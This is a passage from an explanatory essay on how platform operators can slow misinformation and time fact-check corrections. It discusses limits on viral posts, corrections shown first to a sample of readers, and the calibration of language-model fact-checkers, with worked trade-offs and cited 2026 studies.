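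Some recent proposals avoid judging whether claims are true. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends temporary limits on suspicious bursts of sharing and delays for media of unknown origin, because these do not require a perfect classifier. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's recommendation system, proposes that the system stop treating certain predicted patterns of engagement as a sign of quality. It argues that fact-checking at scale is too slow to inform ranking.

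These rules act without using p, but p still determines how much good they do. If a platform slows every fast-growing post and 5% of them are false, the benefit to each reader spared a false claim has to be at least 19 times the harm to each reader whose news comes late for the rule to be worthwhile. A rule that requires human approval also brings back the delay of review. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) models a limit that stops a post at a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approves it, and concludes that reviewing every post with 100 engagements would be too burdensome at scale.

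An operator can also show a correction to a small sample of readers before everyone else. X does something like this when it shows notes to raters first. Using a sample limits the harm if the correction is wrong, and the responses may supply the missing evidence. Suppose that a million readers are still to come, p is 0.6, k is 1.2 times b, and the full check will take six hours. Showing the correction to 5% of them is slightly worse than waiting, and the loss is equivalent to 5,700 fewer people seeing a right correction. But if the responses settled the question within an hour, the operator could expect to reach about 240,000 more people with a right correction. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance of settling the question that quickly is more than about 1 in 40. But readers may share screenshots of the correction, as they did with the AI-written note about the "No Kings" protest,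 so the harm may spread beyond the sample.

### Probabilities an operator can rely on

All these rules need well-calibrated probabilities. A program is well calibrated if, of the claims it calls 80% likely to be false, about 80% are false. Calibration alone is not sufficient. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which always states the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, a program that gave every post on a platform a 5% chance of being false would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of the posts were false, but it would never find a claim worth correcting.

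Language models tend to overstate their confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of scientific claims. If all of that is overconfidence, a stated confidence of 90% corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%, and the limit on the harm ratio for a six-hour check falls from 5.5 to 1.2. An operator who trusted the stated figure would publish many corrections that should have waited.

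Wang and colleagues reduced the gap to 12.9 points by measuring confidence indirectly. Their method compares the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word. It also has the model explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and checks whether the explanations contradict each other. The program answers at once when both signals are strong and searches at length when both are weak, so its confidence determines how long it searches, as in sequential testing.

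Letting a program decline to answer does not guarantee fewer mistakes. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) used 95 claims to test a program that can return "uncertain". It declined six, three of them true and three false, and got two of the other 89 wrong. A simpler program that used the same model with web search answered all 95 and also got two wrong. Declining did not reduce errors here, though the claims were few and mostly easy for the model. Declining is more useful when the evidence is thin, which is rare in a benchmark of settled questions in science, history and geography.

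Most published accuracy figures come from tests on old claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, mostly uses claims that predate its tests, and it warns that models may do worse on new ones. *LiveFact* comes closer to live conditions by giving a model only the evidence that existed three days before a headline, on the day, or three days after. Three-day intervals are still coarse for a rumour that spreads within hours.

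An operator can use its own records to measure the program's calibration in the first hours. It can log the program's probability when each correction is drafted, including corrections it does not publish, and compare that probability with the final verdict. If 80 of every 100 claims logged at 90% turn out to be false, the operator should treat 90% as 80%, and the limit on the harm ratio for a six-hour check drops from 5.5 to 2.4. The log must also include claims that the program dropped, or the operator will not learn how many of them were false.
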